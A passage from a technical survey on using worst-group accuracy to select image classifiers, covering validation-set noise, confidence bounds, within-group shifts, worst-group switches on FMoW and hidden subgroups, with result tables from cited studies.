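JTT's WGA on Waterbirds did not fall with a tenth of the validation set, but it fell by almost 11 points with a twentieth. (The paper's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but its figures show it on Waterbirds.) With seven images, a group's measured accuracy can take only eight values, so many candidates will tie, and the standard error at 87% accuracy is about 13 points. Liu and colleagues also used validation WGA to choose the stopping point from up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds, which gave many chances for a checkpoint to score highest by luck.

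The dip to 84.0% and the recovery to 86.9% are probably chance, since a smaller validation set should not improve selection. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set contains only about nine blond men, yet the result was no worse. The identical scores in the first three rows suggest that the same model was selected each time. Both experiments have only one figure per validation set size, with no measure of how much it would vary with a different subset, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

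BAM lost only 3.6 points at the smallest size, probably because its candidates were nearly equally good. Li and colleagues found that its test WGA on Waterbirds stayed between 88.4% and 90.1% as they varied the extra weight on mistakes from 70 to 180, so a poor choice within that range lowers test WGA by at most 1.7 points. JTT, by contrast, is sensitive to the length of its first training run.

BAM also reached 89.1% when the researchers used the whole validation set without group labels and stopped training where the accuracies of the two classes were closest. This was higher than the results they got with group labels on 10% or 5% of the set. A score that is only indirectly related to WGA can therefore be a better choice than WGA itself if it uses many more examples.

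With very few group labels, a developer may prefer not to set any aside for validation. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) takes this approach in an experiment where the smallest group had seven labelled examples. It uses all of them to retrain the network's last layer and selects by WGA on those same examples, relying on a strong penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

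Unlike the results above, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) includes a case where selecting by worst-group performance did worse than selecting by an average. It studies multi-group learning, which aims for one predictor that does well on many groups. In its artificial data, one solution has lower total loss and another has lower worst-group loss. Over 20 runs with 26,000 training points each, tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260 points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable and sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. The experiment reduced the training data as well as the validation data, so validation noise may not explain all of the reversal.

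### Many groups and the mean of the three worst

A developer can reduce the noise by averaging over several poorly performing groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* tests this with photographs redrawn in styles such as a painting or a cloudy sky. K classes and K styles make K² groups. In the training data, each class appears mostly in one style, while the validation and test sets are balanced.

The experiment used one training method, SUBG, which discards examples until all groups are the same size. The researchers tuned it by average accuracy, by WGA and by top-three accuracy, the mean of the three lowest group accuracies. They repeated this for ten choices of classes and styles per dataset, with five random seeds for each choice. The table gives test WGA in per cent for 64 groups, with standard errors.

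| Dataset | Tuned by average accuracy | Tuned by WGA | Tuned by top-three accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 ± 2.1 | 21.5 ± 1.1 | 22.7 ± 2.3 |
| Birds | 85.3 ± 3.4 | 84.2 ± 3.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 34.3 ± 1.4 |
| Plants | 64.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| Satellite images | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 1.2 |
| Textures | 5.4 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |

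Top-three accuracy beat worst-group accuracy (WGA) as a tuning score on five of the six datasets and lost by half a point on the sixth, dogs. The gains on birds and plants (10 and 7 points) are large compared with their standard errors, but the gain on airplanes is not. Even average accuracy beat WGA on four datasets, in contrast to the large advantage WGA had on Waterbirds and CelebA. The balanced validation sets probably helped average accuracy, because they make it weight every group equally.

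With 16 groups, top-three accuracy did better on three datasets and worse on three. Its advantage therefore seems to require many groups, though the evidence comes from a single training method.

Noise may have affected the search for settings as well as the final choice. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next setting to try from the scores of earlier ones. If WGA is close to zero for nearly every setting, as on the texture images, the scores give little guidance on what to try next. The mean of the three lowest group accuracies is more informative, but the developer wants to maximise WGA. A model whose three lowest group accuracies are 60%, 90% and 90% has a higher mean than one with 75%, 76% and 77%, although its WGA is 15 points lower.

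### Measured gaps and confidence intervals

Sampling error makes fairness gaps look too large for the same reason that it makes WGA look too low. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They compared true and measured disparities using six measures, including the difference between the best and worst group. Every measure was too high on average, even when the model was equally accurate for everyone, and the error grew with the number of groups.

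For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance between groups is zero. But the squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The lowest measured accuracy would be about 65% on average.

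Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance. But Lum and colleagues found that the bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, can fail badly. It repeatedly draws new samples from the validation data and recalculates the figure, which adds a second layer of sampling error. When all groups were equally accurate, none of the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value in 1,000 simulations. With a correction for both layers, between 93% and 99.7% of intervals contained it across four scenarios. The study did not test intervals for WGA, but a minimum calculated on bootstrap samples would have the same two layers of error.

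A simpler lower confidence bound for WGA is the lowest of the one-sided 95% lower bounds on each group's accuracy. It can exceed the true WGA only if the bound for the group with the lowest true accuracy is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the lowest bound comes from a group with 90% measured accuracy on 133 images, it is about 85%. The 5% limit applies to a model fixed in advance. If the model was selected as the best of 50 on the same data, correcting for all 50 lowers the bound to about 79%. The developer can avoid this correction by testing the selected model on new labelled data.

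Other methods give results for many groups at once. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès define a group's disparity as its average performance minus a target. They either bound the disparities of all groups or flag the groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does both with a different type of confidence set. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals for the small groups formed by combining several attributes.

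A handful of examples provides little evidence about a group's accuracy, whatever method is used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the result in a group of a given size must be to count as evidence of a disparity. The same reasoning applies to a minimum accuracy. To show at the 5% level that a model's accuracy is below 90%, a developer must find at least 20 errors among 133 images, or at least 3 among 7. Showing that it is above 90% requires at least 29 images, even if the model classifies them all correctly.

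*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing group sizes, confidence intervals and the smallest difference the data could detect. It also recommends treating a group as unresolved if its sample is too small to support a conclusion. The developer can then collect more examples or merge groups. Merging reduces the noise but may hide low accuracy in one of the merged groups.

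## Shifts that change the examples within a group

More validation images give a more precise estimate of a group's accuracy, but only on images of the same kind. A within-group shift changes the kind of image, for example when the blond men wear glasses only in the test data. If that group was the worst on validation, the shift's effect on its accuracy is the first term of the decomposition given earlier. Unlike a proportion shift, a within-group shift can lower WGA by any amount.

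### What a group's accuracy leaves open

A group's accuracy is an average over the kinds of example in it, so a rare kind has little effect. Suppose a model correctly classifies 92% of blond men without glasses and 60% of blond men with glasses, and 5% of the blond men in the validation set wear glasses. Its validation accuracy on the group is 90.4%, but this would drop to 60% on test data where every blond man wears glasses.

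Let A be the group's accuracy and π the share of one form within the group. Accuracy on the other forms can't exceed 100%, so

accuracy on the form ≥ (A − (1 − π)) / π

If a model's accuracy on a group is 90%, its accuracy must be at least 80% on a form that makes up half the group and at least 50% on one that makes up a fifth. But the model could be wrong on every example of a form that makes up a tenth of the group or less. In general, this is possible whenever a form's share of the group is no larger than the model's error rate on the group.

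Small groups are especially vulnerable to these shifts because a small validation sample may miss some kinds of image entirely. A kind that makes up 1% of waterbirds on land has a 26% chance of being absent from 133 validation images. A large group is also vulnerable if its validation images are too uniform. With 10,000 photographs of blond men without glasses, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be only 0.3 points, but a developer would learn nothing about accuracy on blond men with glasses. Confidence intervals don't reflect this problem because they account only for the error from sampling the same distribution.

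Training can add to the problem, because methods that protect small groups often give those groups' few examples more weight or discard most examples of the larger groups. The model then trains repeatedly on the same few dozen images and may learn features peculiar to them. If the validation images have the same forms as the training images, selecting by validation WGA favours settings that suit those forms.

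### Altering one group in three datasets

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests for this by changing the contents of one small group between training and test. The researchers made the change in three datasets:

- In Coloured MNIST, a model has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 (label 0) from 5–9 (label 1), and colour is the spurious attribute. The researchers rotated the red digits with label 1 by 90 degrees in the test set but not in training.
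- In Waterbirds, they kept only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, among the training images of waterbirds on land. The test images of that group showed only seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans.
- In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test set.

They compared their own method with group DRO and three others that use group labels in training. LISA trains on blended pairs of examples. DFR cuts every group to the size of the smallest and retrains on the balanced subset. PDE starts with a balanced subset and adds more data as training proceeds. They selected models by validation WGA. The table gives test WGA in per cent on the original and altered datasets.

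| Method | Coloured MNIST, original | Coloured MNIST, altered | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, altered | CelebA, original | CelebA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 65.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| New method | 73.6 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

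(The scores on Coloured MNIST are low partly because the dataset's creators flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A model that reads every digit correctly would score about 75%.)

The largest falls in WGA on CelebA are around 30 points, and PDE's is the largest, from 91.0% to 56.3%. The paper reports this fall as "about 34.7%", but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative fall is 38%. PDE's average accuracy hardly moved, from 92.0% to 91.6%, because blond men account for less than 1% of the weight in that average.

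With labels corrected in both the original and altered versions of Waterbirds, the shift lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points from 94.1% and the new method's by 1.4 points from 95.1%. The table shows both methods improving because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, an error the researchers corrected in the altered version. They did not repeat the comparison with corrected labels for the other three methods, so the table probably understates how much those methods' scores fell.

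The ranking changed most on CelebA. PDE had the highest WGA of the five methods on the original data but the fourth highest on the altered data, almost 16 points below the new method. Its position relative to group DRO and LISA is uncertain because its WGA on the altered data had a spread of 11 points over three runs. On Coloured MNIST, LISA dropped from second place to fourth, and on Waterbirds, PDE and DFR swapped third and fourth place.

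The gaps between the five methods also widened, from at most 1.6 points on the original Waterbirds to as much as 14.6 points on the altered version. The 1.6-point gap is smaller than the standard error of accuracy on 133 validation images, so a developer using validation images like the original ones would have almost no basis for choosing between methods that later perform very differently.

The researchers trained new models for the altered datasets and took many of the original results from earlier papers, so differences in implementation may account for some of these falls. The altered test group in CelebA is also small, because few of the blond men wear glasses. If it had 30 images, for example, the standard error at 60% accuracy would be 9 points. These factors alone can't easily explain falls of around 30 points.

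The experiment is less direct evidence about validation WGA because the paper does not report the selected models' validation scores. It also does not describe the validation images of the altered groups, although it does describe the altered training and test images. If the validation images included seabirds or men with glasses, validation WGA might have given some warning.

### Training for shifts inside groups

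Group DRO guards against every mixture of the training groups but treats the examples inside each group as fixed. The new method also lets each group's distribution move. It aims to minimise the highest expected loss over all distributions of the form

sum over all groups g of β_g × Q_g, with distance(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g

Here P_g is the group's training distribution, Q_g is a possible later one, and ε_g limits the distance between them. That distance (an infinite-order Wasserstein distance) is, roughly, the furthest that any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The researchers measure it using the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and they assume that labels don't change.

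Each training step draws an example from a randomly chosen group. The algorithm moves the example's features by up to ε_g in the direction that increases the loss, raises the group's weight according to that loss, and updates the network on the moved example. The procedure minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because some of the moved features may not correspond to any real image.

The method has to assume how large the shift inside each group could be. The researchers set

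ε_g = ε / √n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. On the original Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land would get a radius 7.9 times that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The formula matches uncertainty due to sampling, which shrinks as a group grows. But a group's size does not determine how much the world changes, and a large group can shift just as far as a small one.

The researchers choose ε by creating artificial shifts in the training data. They place the examples of each group along a line according to their features, hold out the 20% at one end for validation, then repeat this with the 20% at the other end. Waterbirds at one end of the line, for instance, tended to have longer beaks than those at the other. The researchers pick the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the minority group. These validation sets are harder than random ones, but they can contain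 only variation that already exists in the training data. If none of the blond men in the training data wear glasses, the validation sets can't test how a model classifies blond men who do.

The new method beat the next best on the altered CelebA by 11.5 points, though some of this lead may come from the special tuning, which the competing methods did not receive. A simpler version, with a single radius for all the data and no protection against changing group proportions, did much worse on Waterbirds and CelebA at every radius tested. The new method still lost 18 points on CelebA, so allowing for shifts within groups reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

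*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that also allows for uncertainty inside groups. In a test on Adult, a dataset of census records, with a shift in education, the method reached a WGA of 61.3%, compared with 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for ERM. The reported spreads are 6.1 points for the method and 3.9 for group DRO, so the advantage over group DRO is uncertain.

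### Satellite images from later years

Unlike the shifts above, the one in FMoW's satellite images is natural. Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM on images from 2002–2013, then measured its average accuracy and its accuracy in the world region where it did worst, out of five. The table gives both in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| | ID validation | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
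|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of the images | 2002–2013 | 2002–2013 | 2013–2016 | 2016–2018 |
| Average accuracy | 61.2 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Worst-region accuracy | 59.2 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 32.3 |

Between ID validation and OOD test, average accuracy fell by 8 points and worst-region accuracy by 27. Koh and colleagues give the accuracy in each region for the two test sets only:

| Region | ID test | OOD test | Change |
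|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

Europe had the lowest accuracy on the ID test set, slightly below Asia, and Africa had the lowest on the OOD test set. The worst region on the ID validation set was probably Europe or Asia, since its images come from the same years as the ID test set. On the OOD validation set it was probably Africa, whose accuracy later fell furthest.

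The regional figures allow us to apply the decomposition if the ID test set stands in for ID validation. Accuracy in Europe fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, so the first term is −2.8 points. The second term is the gap between Africa and Europe on the OOD test set, 32.3 − 55.6 = −23.3 points. The two add up to −26.1. (The fall in worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points because Koh and colleagues find the worst region separately in each run.)

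Most of the fall thus counts as a worst-group switch, even though a within-group shift caused it. Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions on the earlier images, then dropped by 36.8 points. The drop appears in the second term because Africa was not the worst region on the earlier images. A developer who monitored Europe because of the ID figures would have seen a fall of less than 3 points.

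Some of the drop could be because the later images are harder for any model to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this by training a model on the same number of images, half from 2002–2013 and half from 2013–2018. Worst-region accuracy on the OOD test set rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so at least 16 points of the drop came from the lack of recent training data. The remaining 8-point gap to this model's ID figure of 56.9% could reflect harder images or too few recent training images from the worst region.

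Koh and colleagues did not identify what had changed in Africa. The mix of building and land types there differs a lot from other regions, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, but the model performed adequately on African images from the training years. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014 without causing a sharp change in performance. They suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions.

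Group size does not explain the difference either. Africa has 1,582 training images and Oceania 1,641, so the formula ε / √n_g would give them almost the same radius. But Oceania lost only 10.8 points and remained the most accurate region.

A continent is also a coarse group. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of how image distributions differ between places, replaces FMoW's regions with countries because of the large variation within continents. With countries as groups, a change in the mix of African countries would be only a proportion shift. To have enough training data for each group, the study uses only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images.

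Better pretrained networks have raised accuracy in the worst region, but it is still well below average accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested seven pretrained networks, each with five training methods. The best combination reached 40.7% accuracy in the worst region of the OOD test set, compared with 57.4% on average.

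### Rural areas in new countries

In PovertyMap, another dataset in *WILDS*, the same group remains worst. A model predicts household wealth in African villages and towns from satellite images, and is tested on countries that are not in its training data. The groups are urban and rural areas, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth.

With ERM, the correlation in rural areas fell from 0.57 in the training countries to 0.46 in the new ones, and in urban areas it fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Rural areas were worse in both cases, so going by these averages, the second term of the decomposition is zero and the whole fall of 0.11 comes from the first. When Koh and colleagues trained on the same total number of images, drawn from all the countries, the rural correlation in the test countries was 0.60. The rural areas there therefore look different from those the model had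 learned from, rather than being inherently harder to assess.

### Validation images from the years in between

For FMoW, ID validation overestimates worst-region accuracy on the OOD test set by 26.9 points, while OOD validation, which uses data from the years in between, overestimates it by 16.6. Worst-region accuracy was already 10 points lower on the OOD validation set than on the ID one, about 38% of the eventual drop, while average accuracy was less than 2 points lower. With regional figures for those years, a developer could have found the failing region before 2016.

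An intermediate set still can't show how far the shift will go. If the developer had assumed that worst-region accuracy would fall by another 10.3 points, the forecast would have been 38.6%, over 6 points too high. Average accuracy kept falling during the test period, to 48.1% on images from 2017. The developer would therefore need to update the validation figure regularly with new labelled images.

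The intermediate set also helps little in choosing between checkpoints. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) trained networks on FMoW with four settings. They selected a checkpoint from each run in two ways, by average accuracy and by worst-region accuracy on OOD validation. The table gives worst-region accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Batch size is the number of images the network processes per training step.

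| Setting | OOD validation, selected by average | OOD validation, selected by worst region | OOD test, selected by average | OOD test, selected by worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 64 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Batch size 32 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| Batch size 20 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| Batch size 20, higher learning rate, more checkpoints | 51.4 | 52.5 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

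Selecting by worst-region accuracy raised that accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points on validation but by 0.2 to 0.6 points on test. Part of the validation gain would disappear on test even without a shift, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The OOD validation set has only 803 African images, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points at 49% accuracy. Irie and colleagues point out that the validation and test sets are OOD relative to each other, so an improvement on one may not carry over to the other.

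For example, their first setting, selected by worst-region accuracy, scored 50.2% on validation and 31.4% on test, whereas the original ERM network of Koh and colleagues scored lower on validation (48.9%) and higher on test (32.3%). The test difference is within the variation between runs. The four settings, however, rank in the same order by worst-region accuracy on validation and test. Other scores may work better for choosing among FMoW models, such as the average over the hardest part of the validation data that *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes.

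## When a different group becomes the worst

Africa's collapse in the FMoW images appeared almost entirely in the second term of the decomposition, the one for worst-group switches. A switch can come about in four ways, which differ in how much warning the validation set could have given:

- Two labelled groups change places because the shift hurts one more than the other, as with Africa and Europe in FMoW.
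- The validation set lacks the group. A skin-cancer classifier might meet malignant lesions photographed next to a coloured patch, when every validation image with a patch showed a benign one.
- A labelled group hides a subgroup that grows. Beavers might become common among images labelled "aquatic mammal".
- The model relies on a spurious attribute for which nobody drew groups. A developer might test a car classifier on misleading backgrounds but not on misleading objects beside the car.

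### Two labelled groups change places

Let v be the worst group on validation and t a group that does better there. Group t falls below v on the test data only if

fall in t − fall in v > Acc_val(t) − Acc_val(v)

On FMoW's images from the training years, Africa led Europe by 10.7 points, but its accuracy then fell by 34.0 points more than Europe's.

A developer can calculate the right-hand side for every group before deployment. On the same images, Asia led Europe by 0.5 points, the Americas by 3.0 and Oceania by 11.5. Europe and Asia were so close that sampling error alone could swap them, while Africa looked safe. The lead was a poor guide because it doesn't measure how far each group's accuracy will fall.

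This kind of switch is easy to detect once labelled test data are available, because the groups are already defined. The same is true when an X-ray model is used at another hospital and its accuracies for male and female patients diverge.

### A group that the validation set lacks

The skin-cancer example comes from a real dataset, ISIC. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the ISIC training set contains no malignant lesions with patches. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes the patches as artefacts of how the images were taken and says they appear mostly on benign lesions. A model could therefore learn to predict "benign" whenever it detects a patch. If the validation set also contained no malignant lesions with patches, this shortcut would cause no errors there, but the model would later miss cancers with patches.

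No validation score can rule this out without further assumptions. Let f be any model and h a group whose inputs never occur in the validation data. Suppose a second model, f′, gives the same answers as f outside h and a wrong answer on every input in h. The two models agree on every validation example, so they have the same WGA, average accuracy and any other score calculated from their answers. f might be right on every input in h, but any minimum accuracy on h guaranteed by these scores must also hold for f′, so it can't be higher than zero. Collecting more images of the existing groups doesn't raise that minimum.

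Even if nobody would train a model like f′, ordinary training can produce pairs of models that behave in much the same way. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels. One rule uses the background, grass or sand, and another uses the presence of a hump. If every cow in the validation set stands on grass and every camel on sand, both rules score 100%, but they classify a cow in a desert differently. The paper also describes an earlier method, D-BAT, which deliberately trains a set of models to agree on the source data and disagree on OOD inputs.

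### What would have to be true of the new group

The inference can be rescued by assuming that the new group resembles the old ones. Let δ be the total variation distance between the new group and some mixture of the validation groups, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labelled examples. The examples a model gets right form one such set, so

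Acc(new group) ≥ WGA_val − δ

With a validation WGA of 84% and δ = 0.1, accuracy on the new group is at least 74%. If the new group is a mixture of old ones, δ is 0 and the bound is the same as under a proportion shift. When the new group shares no examples with the old ones, δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative, which agrees with the argument about f and f′. But estimating δ requires labelled examples of the new group, and a developer who had those could measure the accuracy directly.

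A different assumption is that old and new groups come from the same population of groups, as when hospitals are drawn at random from a national list. Suppose the validation set covers m hospitals and the model will be used at k others. If all m + k are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so

probability that a new group is the worst = k / (m + k)

With five validation hospitals and one new one, the probability that the new hospital is the worst is 17%, and it takes 19 validation hospitals to bring that down to 5%. With five validation hospitals and five new ones, the probability that a new one is the worst is 50%. These figures ignore ties and sampling error. They also don't measure how much worse the new hospital would be, which could be one point or forty.

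Training breaks this symmetry if the validation hospitals also supplied training images, because the model will probably do better there than elsewhere. Selecting models by validation worst-group accuracy also breaks it, because this favours models that happen to suit the validation hospitals. Symmetry is also a much more plausible assumption for hospitals than for a combination such as malignant lesions with patches, which is missing because patches and benign lesions occur together, not because of a random draw.

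### Results on attributes unseen in training

Experiments offer some evidence on new groups, although most of it concerns groups missing from training rather than from validation. Yang and colleagues included three datasets of this kind in their comparison of training methods:

- ImageNetBG has nine classes of object. The test images show them on backgrounds that the model did not see in training.
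- NICO++ has 60 classes and six attributes, such as autumn, grass and water. The researchers removed every combination of class and attribute with fewer than 75 images from the training set.
- Living17 has 17 classes of living things, and the test images show different subclasses from the training images.

The table gives test WGA in per cent when no attribute labels were available for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups had to balance classes instead. CRT trains a network normally, then retrains its last layer on class-balanced samples. ReWeightCRT does the same but weights the classes instead of resampling them. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their WGA is the accuracy of the worst class.

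| Method | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.8 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| Group DRO | 76.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Resampling by class | 77.7 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Reweighting by class | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| CRT | 78.2 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| ReWeightCRT | 77.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |
| DFR | 74.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |

No method beat ERM on all three datasets. ReWeightCRT has the highest mean in the table, only 1.5 points above ERM's. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced either the last layer or the rest of the network. Balancing the last layer raised WGA by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those dominated by unequal classes. On datasets with unseen attributes, balancing either part lowered WGA by 0.4 points. This makes sense because rebalancing gives rare groups more weight, which is impossible for a group with no training examples.

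The NICO++ figures can change a lot with just a few predictions. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test images per combination, but CRT scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images, so the worst groups must be smaller, probably a handful of images. If a group had three images, one more correct answer would raise a model's accuracy on it from 33.3% to 66.7%.

Selecting a checkpoint still worked fairly well. Stopping at the highest worst-class validation accuracy lost 0.7 points of test WGA relative to the oracle on ImageNetBG, 1.6 on Living17 and 5.3 on NICO++, compared with a mean of 2.4 over all 12 datasets. Living17's validation set is a tenth of the images outside the test set, so it probably contains the same subclasses as the training set. If so, a validation set without the new subclasses was good enough for choosing when to stop. But this is a lenient test,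 since training usually improves a network on old and new subclasses together for much of a run. On NICO++, the validation set keeps the combinations that were removed from training, so a developer who labels the attributes would know about them even though the model never trained on them.

To and colleagues later got higher scores on all three datasets with diverse prototypical ensembles (DPE). This method keeps the features of a network trained by ERM and replaces the last layer with 15 classifiers. Each classifier stores a prototype point for every class and gives the highest score to the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's features. A penalty pushes different classifiers' prototypes for the same class apart so that the classifiers use different features. DPE then averages their predictions. To and colleagues tested it on an ordinary ERM network and on one trained for longer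 with more varied images. The table gives test WGA in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with DPE | Stronger ERM | Stronger ERM with DPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Living17 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |

On ImageNetBG, better ordinary training alone gained 9.6 points, and DPE added only 1.7 more. On NICO++, DPE has probably trained on the "unseen" combinations, because it trains its prototypes on validation images. Its 50.0% result also has the same problem of very small groups. The gains of 6 and almost 10 points on Living17 are the most convincing.

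Even so, the Living17 test subclasses may not have been entirely new. Yang and colleagues trained their network from scratch and got 27.7% with ERM, whereas To and colleagues got 48.0% and describe using a pretrained image network. If that network was pretrained on ImageNet, as is usual, it had already been trained on the test subclasses, because Living17 takes its images from ImageNet.

### A subgroup hidden inside a labelled group

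Worst-group accuracy on a validation set can miss a failure even when the set contains the failing examples, as with the few blond men in glasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in medical imaging and called it hidden stratification.

Suppose a model's accuracy is r on the usual examples of a group and s on a harder subgroup, which makes up a share π of the group. The group's accuracy is then r − π(r − s). If the worst group on validation has accuracy w and stays there, the group with the hidden subgroup becomes the new worst group once

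π > (r − w) / (r − s)

Suppose a model recognises 40% of beavers and 92% of other aquatic mammals, and the worst class on validation has an accuracy of 85%. When beavers make up 4% of aquatic mammals, accuracy on the class is 89.9%, which hides the low accuracy on beavers. Aquatic mammals become the worst class when the share of beavers passes 13.5%, and accuracy on the class drops to 66% when it reaches half. If beavers were a separate group, this would be a proportion shift, and validation WGA would have been 40% from the start.

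Sometimes the model's validation errors reveal such subgroups. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) converts the validation images of one class to features using CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the images the model got right from those it got wrong. Because CLIP places text in the same feature space, the method can also find the caption that best matches the errors.

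One test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 superclasses of five. For each superclass, the researchers removed much of one subclass, such as beavers, from the training data, and the model had to predict the superclass. The caption naming the rare subclass ranked first for 80% of the superclasses and in the top two for 95%. In another test, a model predicted the age of people in CelebA photographs after training on data that linked age with gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors.

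The researchers had planted the problem in both tests, but the method also found patterns that nobody had planted. On CIFAR-10, a simpler image dataset, it identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard for a model trained on a fifth of the data. However, it can only learn from errors that occur in the validation set, and one beaver in a group of 133 images is too few to form a pattern.

### A second shortcut

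Many benchmarks have only one labelled spurious attribute, or shortcut, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises Waterbirds and CelebA as too simple for this reason. Real images usually contain several shortcuts.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They used the UrbanCars dataset, whose images are labeled for the car's body type, the background and the accompanying object (described in the paper's supplement), so researchers can measure reliance on each shortcut separately.

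A hypothetical model of the same task shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier recognises the car itself correctly 90% of the time, whatever else is in the picture. It weights each cue by the logarithm of the cue's odds of being right. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, so each gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, while the car gets ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. A developer then balances the training data by background. The background no longer predicts the label, so its weight falls to zero, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time and keeps its weight.

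| Cues that match the car | Share of original training images | Accuracy using all cues | Accuracy without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 90.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Background only | 4.75 | 90 | 0 |
| Object only | 4.75 | 90 | 100 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

On images where only the object was misleading, the background offset the object's effect on the original classifier, so the prediction depended on the car. Without the background, the object always outweighs the car, and accuracy on these images drops from 90% to zero.

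If the validation set has the same mix of cues as the original training data, its WGA can favor the new classifier, the old one or neither, depending on how the images are grouped. With groups defined by car and background, WGA rises from 85.5% for the old classifier to 95% for the new one. With groups defined by car and object, it falls from 85.5% to zero. With all eight groups, it is zero for both classifiers, because both fail when both cues are misleading.

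Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, found that standard OOD benchmarks also contain spurious correlations that their group labels don't fully capture. *Out of Spuriousity* lists five further attributes in CelebA that could act as shortcuts because they are so unevenly distributed: no beard, young, heavy makeup, lipstick and pale skin. A classifier might stop using gender to predict blond hair and use makeup instead.

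Yang and colleagues mention the risk as a limitation of their comparison, which considers one spurious attribute per dataset. The small losses they found when selecting models by worst-class accuracy therefore don't show how well a selected model would do on groups defined by another attribute.

### How finely to draw the groups

Dividing the validation set into finer groups exposes more of these failures but leaves fewer images in each group. If a developer split each Waterbirds validation group evenly by one more attribute, the smallest would shrink from 133 images to about 66, and the standard error of a 90% accuracy estimate would grow from 2.6 to 3.7 points. A second split would leave about 33 images and a standard error of 5.2 points.

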